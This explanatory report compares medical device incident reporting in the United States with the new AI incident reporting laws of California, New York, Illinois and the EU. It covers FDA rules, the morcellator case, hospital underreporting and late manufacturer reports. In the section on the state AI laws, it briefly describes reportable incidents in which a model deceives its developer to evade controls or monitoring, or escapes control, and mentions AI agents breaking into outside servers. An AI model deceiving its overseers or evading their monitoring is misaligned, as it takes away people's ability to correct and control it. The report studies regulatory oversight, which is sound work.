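# Why mandatory AI incident reporting may be underused: the evidence from medical device surveillance

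## How device makers and AI developers are required to report harm

Incident reporting laws require companies, and sometimes the institutions that use their products, to tell a regulator when a product has seriously harmed someone or could easily have done so. Reports from ordinary use can help regulators find faults that testing before sale misses. For example, a fault that affects one user in ten thousand will seldom appear in a trial with a few hundred participants.

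Medical devices in the United States have been subject to mandatory incident reporting for four decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its first reporting rule in 1984, and by the agency's account it took effect for manufacturers and importers on 13 December of that year. Hospitals have had their own reporting duty since November 1991. For AI developers, California's law on the most capable models took effect in January 2026, New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027, and the European Union has postponed part of its own scheme. The AI record is too short to show whether these laws will produce the reports legislators expect. Researchers and prosecutors have examined much of the longer device record, so it is a sensible place to look for warnings. However, the comparison holds only where the two sets of rules are alike, and they differ in several places.

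### Medical devices in the United States

*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities" to report incidents. These facilities include hospitals, outpatient surgery centres, nursing homes, and outpatient clinics for diagnosis or treatment. Distributors must keep records of incidents but need not report them. The rules do not apply to the offices of physicians, dentists, optometrists or nurse practitioners.

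Individual clinicians have no duty to report to the FDA, wherever they work, though they may report voluntarily, as any member of the public may. A hospital is considered aware of an event once its medical personnel learn of it, so its legal duty to report depends on the knowledge of people who have no such duty themselves. To address this, the regulation requires each facility to keep written procedures for passing such information on.

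Three sorts of event call for a report:

- a death that a device caused or contributed to, or may have;
- a serious injury with the same possible link, meaning one that threatens life, leaves permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent it;
- a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform to specification or as intended, where a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

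The malfunction category matters a great deal for the comparison with AI because it covers events in which no one was harmed. For example, a manufacturer may have to report a pump that delivers the wrong dose on a test bench.

The standard of proof is low. Information need only "reasonably suggest" a link between the device and the harm, and a professional opinion can be enough. The link may involve user error or poor labelling as well as a broken part. However, no report is due if a person qualified to make a medical judgment could reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. Physicians, nurses, biomedical engineers and risk managers all qualify, and the rule does not exclude employees of the company or hospital that would otherwise have to report. The company or hospital must keep the reasoning in a file that FDA staff may inspect and copy.

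Deadlines and recipients differ by reporter, as the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lays out:

| Reporter | Event | Recipient | Time allowed after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for action against a substantial public health risk, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |
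| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 work days |

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions. Serious injuries in hospitals normally reach the FDA through the manufacturer, though each hospital must also send the agency a yearly summary. If a device injures a patient on 1 March and a nurse notes the injury that day, the hospital has ten work days to report it to the manufacturer, which then has thirty calendar days to report it to the FDA. The agency may therefore first hear of the case in mid-April even if everyone obeys the law. If the hospital never reports the injury, the manufacturer may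 never learn of it, in which case it breaks no rule by filing nothing.

Every deadline runs from the awareness date, the day a company or hospital counts as having learned of the event. For a manufacturer's ordinary 30-day report, this is the day any employee learns of the event, even, in principle, a sales representative who hears a surgeon complain. The five-day deadline for urgent public health risks starts only when a manager over regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or someone whose job includes collecting adverse event reports, learns that the company must act. That knowledge can come from a trend in the company's own data.

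Manufacturers must also seek out information they don't already have. Under the current eCFR section, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, information is "reasonably known" if the company could get it by contacting the hospital or testing the device. The company must investigate each event, explain any gaps in its report, and file a supplement when missing information turns up.

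The FDA may release any device report once it has removed trade secrets and personal details, and it publishes reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. It cannot name the hospital that filed a report except in a few circumstances, such as an enforcement action or a communication with the manufacturer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. Failure to file can lead to enforcement action, though there are limits on civil fines. The FDA can also exempt a company from reporting or let it report less often.

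### The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. Both thresholds are materially the same in all three states, according to a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

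The reportable event is a "critical safety incident". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list the same four kinds, and California's definition matches them in substance:

1. Someone without authority gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters set in training), alters them or copies them out, and a death or bodily injury results.
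2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm.
3. A loss of control over a frontier model causes a death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does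 not count towards the $1 billion.

The list covers fewer near misses than the device rules do. Three of its four kinds of incident require that harm has already happened. The fourth does not, but it requires both deception of the developer and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That is much stricter than the device rules' test of whether a fault would be likely to injure somebody if it recurred. If an AI agent broke into an outside company's servers and took data, causing a few million dollars of loss but no injuries, the incident would probably not meet the definition unless it fell under the deception clause. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a review of such break-ins published on 30 November, concluded that none so far had clearly met the definition.

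The laws differ more on when the deadline starts. California allows fifteen days from "discovering" the incident, according to the text of its reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. The difference could be larger than that between fifteen days and 72 hours, since a developer in California might argue that it had discovered nothing until its internal investigation was over. All three states also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The device rules specify whose knowledge inside the company counts, but none of the three state laws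 does.

The three state AI laws call for much less information in an incident report than the device rules do. California and New York provide for a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and a note of whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Illinois requires the first three. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report, whereas a device manufacturer must. The reporting sections of the three laws do not give the regulator a right to inspect a developer's files on incidents it decided not to report. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028, but the audit covers the section on safety frameworks and transparency, not the separate section on the duty to report incidents.

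No state law requires businesses that use a frontier model to report anything, so they have no legal duty like the one hospitals have in the device system. Members of the public can report voluntarily. In California, they can use a portal linked from the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also receives the developers' reports.

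### The EU AI Act

The European Union built its reporting duties around a different event, the "serious incident". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines it as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
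- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or to the environment.

Under the European definition, serious injury to one person is enough to make an incident serious, and there is no minimum sum for property damage. The definition's treatment of causation is close to that of the device rules. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) described the Commission's view that an indirect link is enough. For example, if an AI system misreads a medical test and a clinician acts on the mistake, the resulting harm is reportable. However, the definition does not cover a malfunction that has not yet led to one of the four harms.

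Article 73, one of two articles that use the definition, covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses or in products that already fall under safety law. Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally no later than fifteen days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Reports go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. If the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, reports mostly go to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI.

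Article 73 also makes an exception for medical devices. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries remain covered by the older reporting system under the EU's device regulations.

Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class that the act as adopted in 2024 presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as a means of showing compliance: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for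 a death and fifteen for the remaining harms. Developers who follow the code then send updates every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within sixty days of resolving the incident. The code includes cybersecurity breaches even though they are not among the four harms in the act. The Commission's guidance says they count as serious incidents, but, as Fischer and Presta noted, that guidance is not binding.

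### What is in force in December 2026

The main terms of the five AI reporting duties are these:

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if imminent danger to life or limb | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | $1 million | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2027 |
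| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent danger | Office within the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Reports exempt; anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Reports exempt; first anonymised yearly summary by 1 January 2029 |
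| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force since August 2025) | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Confidentiality rules apply; no duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed in practice to December 2027 and August 2028) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Confidentiality rules apply; no duty to publish reports |

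As of December 2026, only California's law and Article 55 require a frontier developer to report anything. Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such break-ins. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the State Legislature's code listing, and most of the Illinois act takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

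Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the act's own list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety law, including medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the reporting deadlines in Article 73, but the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, so in practice it applies to nobody while the high-risk rules are on hold. The delay may also mean that some older systems never come under Article 73, because systems in the sensitive-use list that are on the market before December 2027 will come under the high-risk requirements only if their providers substantially modify them later. Systems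 meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

Under the American AI rules in the table, every frontier developer must report, but the fines apply only to large ones, so a company with a very capable model and revenue below $500 million can ignore the deadline without risking these penalties. The reports are also almost entirely secret. Researchers could study device reporting because the FDA publishes individual reports with dates, but a yearly summary of anonymised totals will not let anyone outside the regulator check whether a given AI incident report was late or was filed at all.

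### How to judge a reporting system

The basic measure of a reporting law is *completeness*, the share of reportable events that reach the regulator as reports:

completeness = reports received ÷ reportable events

Regulators usually cannot measure completeness, the share of reportable events that are reported, because reports are their main way of learning about events. Suppose a regulator receives 300 reports about a device in a year. Completeness is 75% if there were 400 reportable events and 3% if there were 10,000, and the regulator cannot tell from the reports which is true. Estimating the total requires finding events another way, such as through patient records, an implant registry or lawsuit files, and each of these covers only some hospitals, products or years. Most completeness figures therefore describe only a particular setting, and it is risky to apply them to other devices.

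The numerator, the count of reports, also has problems. A hospital and a manufacturer may both report the same death. Many reports concern harm that the device did not cause, because the law requires a report when the device is only suspected of causing it. A careful estimate has to match individual reports to events.

The reporting rate also depends on whether it is calculated from legally reportable events or from all harmful events. Under the device rules, an event becomes reportable only when a manufacturer, importer or facility becomes aware of it. If a patient mentions an injury only to a doctor in private practice, who tells nobody, the injury is not strictly a reportable event and its absence from the database breaks no law, though anyone interested in safety would still want it counted. A low rate among reportable events suggests that those required to report are disobeying the rules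 or are at least confused about them, while a low rate among all harmful events may mean only that the law requires too few people to report. A company's AI system logs could help raise the rate among all harmful events, because they may record events that no person has noticed, but only if somebody reads them.

*Timeliness* is whether a report arrives within the legal deadline, counted from the awareness date. A report filed six months late still adds to completeness, but it may come too late to protect the next patient. A timely report can also describe an old injury. If a manufacturer first hears in June of an injury from the previous year and files within thirty days, the report is timely. Because the reporter supplies the awareness date, a company that is slow to recognise complaints, or records a later awareness date than it should, appears to report more promptly than it does.

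Both measures belong to *passive surveillance*, in which the regulator waits for people to file reports, whether by choice or obligation. In *active surveillance*, somebody searches records, registries or logs for events, whether or not anyone has complained. The FDA uses both. Its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* overview calls mandatory reporting one of several surveillance tools, and separate regulations in the eCFR define "postmarket surveillance" as the "active, systematic, scientifically valid collection" of data about a device on the market. Article 72 of the EU AI Act also requires active surveillance, since providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. That duty, too, will not apply until the postponed high-risk rules take effect. Active surveillance can also supply the divisor needed to turn counts of passive reports into rates.

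Reports can also increase when a device has not become more dangerous. *Stimulated reporting* is a surge of reports that follows publicity, a recall or a lawsuit. If a device injures 1,000 people every year and 5% of the injuries are reported, the regulator receives 50 reports a year. If a newspaper investigation then prompts more doctors and patients to come forward, and the share reported rises to 30%, the regulator receives 300, six times as many for the same number of injuries. Many of the new reports may concern old injuries, which makes it harder to tell when the harm occurred. Report counts are therefore weak evidence that a product has become more dangerous or that it is safe.

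In this report, a legal reporting channel is *underused* when it receives far fewer reports than there are events it was built to capture. The FDA described receiving several hundred thousand device reports a year, but a channel that busy can still miss most of those events. The New York State Legislature wrote that it wanted reports so that government could monitor the emergence of dangerous capabilities. If the RAISE Act's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of the events that would show such capabilities, the channel will be underused even if developers comply fully. When California publishes its first yearly summary, a count near zero could mean that little went wrong, that what went wrong fell below the reporting threshold, or that developers did not report it, and anonymised totals will not be enough to tell which.

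## Hospitals that did not report: the case of power morcellators

A power morcellator is a surgical tool that cuts tissue inside the body into pieces small enough to remove through a short incision. Gynaecologists used them to remove fibroids, which are noncancerous growths in the uterus, or the uterus itself. Patients recovered faster than after open surgery. The danger comes from uterine sarcoma, a rare and aggressive cancer that can look like a fibroid and is hard to diagnose before an operation. If a surgeon cuts up a hidden sarcoma, the morcellator may spread cancerous tissue through the abdomen and pelvis, making the patient much less likely to survive long term.

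The FDA cleared the first power morcellator for sale in June 1991. It received its first reports of one spreading an unsuspected cancer in December 2013, according to *Medical Devices* (2017), an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). For all but five months of those 22 years, American hospitals were legally required to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. GAO checked the FDA's account against the public database, where usable data began in January 1996. The missing earlier years probably matter little, because the first model labelled for gynaecological surgery was not released until May 1995.

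### What the FDA and surgeons already knew

FDA officials told GAO they had known since 1991 that power morcellators could spread tissue, cancerous or not. The labels of 12 of the 25 morcellators the agency cleared advised surgeons to cut inside a bag if they knew or suspected the tissue was cancerous. GAO also found 30 journal articles, published between 1980 and 2012, that mentioned the risk of scattering tissue or the need to remove every fragment. Most were case studies or other small studies, and none estimated how often morcellators spread tissue.

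The disagreement was over how often a supposed fibroid turns out to be a sarcoma, with published estimates ranging from about 1 in 1,000 women to 1 in 10,000. A 2012 study of 1,091 morcellations at one hospital found a rate nine times the 1 in 10,000 that doctors were then quoting to patients, but that rate represents only about one case. In April 2014 the FDA reviewed the literature and estimated 1 in 350. One professional society replied that 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 2,000 was closer, and the FDA acknowledged that it had few studies to work with.

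Incident reports might have started that argument sooner, but they could not have settled it, because they do not show how many women had the operation safely. The FDA began forming a review team in the month the first reports arrived, and four months later it published its estimate and discouraged the use of morcellators on fibroids. Ethicon, one of the manufacturers, withdrew its models worldwide in July 2014. That November the FDA warned against using the tools in most women having fibroid surgery and recommended a boxed warning on the label.

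A patient, the physician Amy Reed, and her husband, the heart surgeon Hooman Noorchashm, raised the alarm about power morcellators. *Advances and Challenges in Minimally Invasive Myomectomy*, a 2025 clinical review, traces the public concern to her case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2013. The couple campaigned for a ban on the tools while Reed was being treated for recurrences of her cancer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2015). The FDA received a first notification in November 2013. The first formal reports came in December, the same month The Wall Street Journal published an article on the event. The agency's quick response therefore followed both press coverage and reports, and it is hard to say which prompted it.

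### Who filed the reports that followed

By September 2016 the FDA had identified 285 reports of morcellators spreading an unsuspected cancer. Manufacturers had filed over 88% of them, and about 10% were voluntary reports from patients, families and physicians. Hospitals and other user facilities had filed less than 2%, or at most five reports.

That last figure makes hospitals look worse than it should. The FDA classes the spread of a hidden cancer as a serious injury, which a hospital normally reports to the manufacturer and not to the agency. Some of the 250 or so manufacturer reports may therefore have begun with a hospital reporting as the law requires. Others probably began with a lawsuit or a news story. FDA officials told GAO that publicity and litigation can lead people to report old events to manufacturers, which is known as stimulated reporting. The dates fit this explanation,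 since only 5 of the 285 reports concerned events after the warning of November 2014. Surgeons had also largely stopped using the tools by then. In a study of about 203,000 hysterectomies, the share of minimally invasive procedures that used a morcellator fell from 13.5% to under 3%.

The absence of reports before December 2013 is better evidence of a failure, because reports could have reached the FDA by either route. If a hospital had told a manufacturer that a morcellator had spread a patient's cancer, the manufacturer should have told the FDA, but the FDA received no such report. Marcia Crosse, the GAO director responsible for the investigation, told The Cancer Letter in an interview (*Marcia Crosse*), "I think it's a failure because reports were not being filed."

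### The hospital duty and its record

GAO had already warned of the problem in *Medical Devices* (1986), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about the most significant problems staff had had with ten kinds of device in 1984. Staff described nearly 1,200 problems, 99% of which had never reached the FDA. Hospitals had reported only about half of the problems to anyone outside, mostly orally. When a patient had been injured, they told an outside organisation less than half the time.

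Hospitals had no duty to report in 1984, so the 99% does not measure how many broke the law. Many of the problems were minor, but staff judged that 37% could have caused serious injury or death. Even if every problem the FDA heard about had been one of these, the agency would have heard of only about 3 in 100 of them. GAO accepted that the FDA might not need to know about every problem, but considered a loss of 99% too high for any effective surveillance system.

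The rule requiring manufacturers to report took effect just after the period GAO studied. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, suggested that the rule would solve many of the problems. GAO expected only a slight improvement, because manufacturers could not report what hospitals had never told them. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) describes how hospitals still rarely reported and Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. The act extended the reporting duty to hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities.

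In January 1994, more than two years after the new reporting duty took effect, the FDA had still not published its final regulation, and few users knew about the new reporting system, according to GAO's *Safe Medical Devices* (1994). Manufacturers sent the FDA almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the previous four years, GAO found in its 1997 review. That increase does not show that hospitals were complying, since manufacturers also learn of events from patients, lawyers and their own staff. GAO also found that the FDA did not systematically ensure that reported problems received prompt attention.

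Manufacturers still file most of the reports in the FDA's MAUDE database. *Understanding Variation Among Medical Device Reporting Sources*, an analysis of reports from 2005 to 2022, found that hospitals and other facilities indicated a problem with the product in 56.7% of their reports, while manufacturers did so in 29.2% of theirs. Manufacturers may be reluctant to blame their own products, or may have ruled out a fault after investigating. Hospitals may also report mainly when something has visibly broken. Whichever explanations apply, a database made up mostly of manufacturers' reports gives a different picture of the causes of harm than hospitals' reports would.

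### The inspections of 2015

In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals to check whether they were meeting their duty to report. It chose hospitals where it knew that morcellators, or infections from contaminated duodenoscopes (flexible tubes that doctors pass down the throat), had harmed patients but could find no matching reports in its database. It found late or missing reports at 12 of the 17, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths Linked To Medical Devices* (2016). Six had failed to report both deaths and injuries properly, five had failed to report injuries properly, and one inspection looked only at a death. Massachusetts General Hospital had reported two deaths 10 and 18 months late, when the limit was ten work days. Brigham and Women's was among the hospitals that had not reported deaths as required. The FDA had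 redacted so much that readers often could not tell which device was involved.

The FDA picked hospitals that it already suspected, so 12 out of 17 is not a reliable estimate of the rate among hospitals in general. The agency argued that the problem was widespread by comparing the number of hospitals in the country with the number of reports it received. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, concluded that some hospitals did "limited to no reporting", and that staff often did not know the rules or had no training in them. *FDA Targets 15 Hospitals Over Significant Deviations from Medical Device Reporting Regulation* (Brennan, 2016) reported that some hospitals did not even have the written procedures that the regulation requires.

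Several hospitals disputed the findings. NewYork-Presbyterian said it had filed its reports as the regulations required. Advocate Lutheran General, near Chicago, said a review of medical records had confirmed that infection caused none of the ten deaths the inspector had listed. If that is right, the hospital may have had nothing to report, although the legal test is only whether a device may have contributed to a death. The UCLA medical centre in Los Angeles said it had told the FDA about its cases promptly and that the agency then asked for duplicate reports through another system. The American Hospital Association similarly asked the FDA, in its plans for hospital reporting, to build on existing safety work and avoid a "potentially duplicative event reporting structure", according to Citeline's *Hospitals Prefer Existing Mechanisms To Report Device Safety Issues, Says AHA*.

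The FDA fined none of the 17 hospitals. It met with some of them about corrective plans, and Shuren said it would take no further action beyond publishing the findings. FDA officials told GAO that they could enforce the reporting duty against hospitals but generally concentrated on manufacturers. In the 2015 fiscal year, the agency carried out 2,185 device inspections, looked at incident reporting in 875 of them, and found problems in 284. A hospital that ignored its duty to report therefore ran little risk of being penalised, or of being discovered before a patient or journalist drew attention to a case.

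### Events that clinicians do not recognise

A clinician may not recognise that an event should be reported, or may recognise it and still not report it. More time, legal protection or the threat of a fine might lead clinicians to report the events they recognise, but would do little to help them recognise the rest. That would require a clearer definition of a reportable event, or someone else to search the records.

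Hospitals seem not to have reported morcellator injuries mostly because physicians did not recognise them as reportable. Officials at two hospitals and a physicians' group told GAO that, before November 2014, physicians would probably not have considered the spread of a hidden cancer a reportable event, because the device had cut up and removed tissue as intended. Three organisations are a small sample, but their explanation fits the absence of reports. Physicians who reasoned this way misread the law, under which an injury can be reportable even if the device did not malfunction. The FDA clarified in November 2014 that this kind of injury was reportable.

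The same misunderstanding could arise under the EU AI Act, which also does not require a malfunction for an incident to be reportable. A hospital or company whose AI system worked as designed may not think it needs to report the resulting harm.

Surgeons may also classify an injury as a known complication of the operation, perhaps one mentioned on the consent form the patient signed. Calling it a complication does not exempt it from the reporting rules, but makes it seem ordinary. A surgeon who sees one case every few years also cannot tell that the rate is higher than textbook estimates.

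Doubt about what caused an injury also discourages reporting. A device can injure someone because of a manufacturing defect, poor maintenance or a user's error, and the patient's illness may produce the same symptoms. Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2025), in *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, interviewed 31 people in Israel's health service, government and industry, and found that this uncertainty made it unclear who was accountable. GAO's 1986 survey found that staff in American hospitals were more likely to tell an outside organisation about a problem they blamed on the manufacturer, such as a design flaw, than about one they blamed on a user.

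Researchers know much less about what makes hospital staff recognise an incident than about why they don't report one they have recognised. Polisena, Gagliardi and colleagues (2015), in *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, reviewed 30 studies of hospital staff and found only one that dealt with what makes people recognise an incident. Half of the 30 were surveys. In a survey, a nurse can explain why she did not report an event only if she remembers it and connected it with a device.

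### Events that clinicians recognise but do not report

There is good evidence that staff also keep quiet about events they recognise. Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, combined 19 surveys about device reporting, all but one of them from India. About 45% of respondents had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one, even though 94% agreed that reporting makes patients safer. The 45% and 17% figures come from overlapping sets of surveys, so they do not show exactly how many staff stayed silent, and Indian staff report voluntarily. Still, the gap between the two figures is too wide for lack of recognition to explain it.

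Surgeons in richer health systems seem to behave similarly. *Factors influencing the reporting of adverse medical device events* (Gagliardi, Ducey and colleagues, 2018) found, from interviews with Canadian physicians who implant higher-risk devices, that most did not regularly report adverse events. The sample was small and probably not typical. *We can't get along without each other*, a related paper, was based on interviews with 22 physicians who implant heart and orthopaedic devices, out of 561 invited. Physicians who agree to talk about device safety are likely to care about it more than most, so underreporting could well be more common than these interviews suggest.

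Polisena and colleagues found four main reasons why staff do not report:

- they fear punishment or censure;
- they are unsure what they should report;
- they do not know how anyone will use the report;
- they lack time.

Only two of the 30 studies were specifically about medical devices or equipment, and many were about reports to the hospital's own safety system. The review could not establish which reason matters most.

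The evidence that fear discourages reporting is mixed. Staff in many of the studies mentioned blame, managerial scrutiny or legal penalties, but respondents in three said their organisation supported reporting and did not have a culture of blame. The rule that normally keeps hospitals' names out of published device reports should reduce the risk, though a surgeon worried about a lawsuit may not know about it or find it reassuring.

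Lack of time and lack of feedback probably reinforce each other. In one Australian survey, more than half of the doctors thought the incident form took too long or the incident was too trivial. In the same research, over half of doctors and nurses said they heard nothing back after reporting and could not tell whether anything had changed. A busy doctor has little reason to fill in a second form if the first got no response. In 1997, the GAO criticized the FDA for not systematically following up reported problems, which suggests that doubts about whether reporting changed anything were sometimes justified.

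A constant complaint has been that health professionals do not know about the reporting system. In 1986 slightly more than half of the hospital professionals GAO surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting programme. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, published in 2024, reports a US survey in which about 245 physicians answered questions about drugs and devices together. Asked why they might not report to the FDA, 68% said they did not know how, 68% said they had no time, and 55% said they did not know they should. Two-thirds thought they were likely to report an event, but only half thought the average colleague would. People tend to overstate their own good behaviour in such surveys, so the answer about colleagues may be more accurate.

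The 55% were not wrong about the law, which puts the duty to report on the hospital. It is somewhat encouraging that 85% of the physicians in the same survey said they would tell their own health system, because that would start the hospital's deadline. Whether the hospital then told the FDA or the manufacturer would depend on it having a procedure and following it, and several of the hospitals inspected in 2015 did not do both.

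Evidence from medicines suggests that the missing reports do not mostly concern trivial events. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for adverse drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

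In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. Seriousness made no apparent difference in hospitals, where the median was 95% in the five studies that looked at more serious reactions. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

These figures are for drugs and do not apply directly to devices. The studies counted every reaction researchers could find, including those nobody had a legal duty to report. A broken device is also easier to notice than a drug reaction that resembles the patient's illness. But cancer spread by a morcellator is more like the drug reaction, because it appears after the operation and the device shows no sign of a fault.

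## How late manufacturers' reports arrive: 4.4 million filings examined

Hospitals file few reports, so the FDA depends mainly on manufacturers, which send more than 95% of the reports in the MAUDE database (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). The trade news site MedTech Dive described an analysis that traced almost half of the FDA's device safety communications from 2011 to 2019 to incident reports. Late reports can therefore delay safety warnings.

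Late reports are easier to measure than unreported events, because a manufacturer can enter the date it learned of an event and the FDA records the date the report arrived. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the two dates in manufacturers' initial reports from 1 September 2019 to 31 December 2022. The 4,432,548 reports came from 3,028 companies and covered 88,448 devices. Deaths accounted for 13,587 of the reports, injuries for 1,552,268 and malfunctions for 2,866,693.

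### How the researchers measured lateness

Everhart and colleagues counted the days between the manufacturer's stated awareness date and the FDA's receipt of the report, and treated anything over 30 days as late. If a company said it learned of an injury on 1 March and the FDA received the report on 15 April, the report took 45 days and was 15 days overdue. The results were:

| Time from awareness to receipt | Reports | Share of all reports | Share of reports with usable dates |
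|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% | 84.0% |
| 31 to 180 days (late) | 197,606 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| More than 180 days (late) | 402,891 | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% | – |

The two late groups add up to 600,497 reports, or 13.5% of the total. About two-thirds of them took more than 180 days, so most late reports missed the deadline by at least five months. An extra week or two of fact-checking would not explain delays that long.

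The pandemic may explain some of the delay, since it covered most of the study period. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* described a backlog of devices awaiting investigation. But a manufacturer can report what it knows before it finishes investigating, then send a supplement later.

Press coverage generally used a larger number. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the journal's press release, said that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. That total includes the 685,094 reports without usable dates, and nobody knows how many of those were late. The study itself concluded, more carefully, that nearly a third of reports were "not demonstrably submitted" on time. The dates companies gave allow a range:

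- if every report without a usable date was on time, 600,497 ÷ 4,432,548 = 13.5% were late;
- if every one of them was late, (600,497 + 685,094) ÷ 4,432,548 = 29.0% were late.

Excluding those reports gives 600,497 ÷ 3,747,454, or 16.0%. That estimate is fair only if the companies that gave no usable date were about as punctual as the rest. They may not have been, because a company that knows it is late has a reason to leave the date blank. Other invalid dates look more like typing errors, since they would mean the FDA received the report before the company learned of the event.

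The 71% on-time figure may be too high. Manufacturers must report some events within five work days, but MAUDE does not mark which ones, as MedTech Dive noted. The study counts a report that took three weeks as on time even if the law allowed only five work days.

Reports of deaths were the least likely to be late. BMJ Group's figures include 1,004 late reports of deaths (7.4% of all death reports), 198,051 of injuries (12.8%) and 401,442 of malfunctions (14.0%). These percentages are minimums, because the totals include reports without usable dates.

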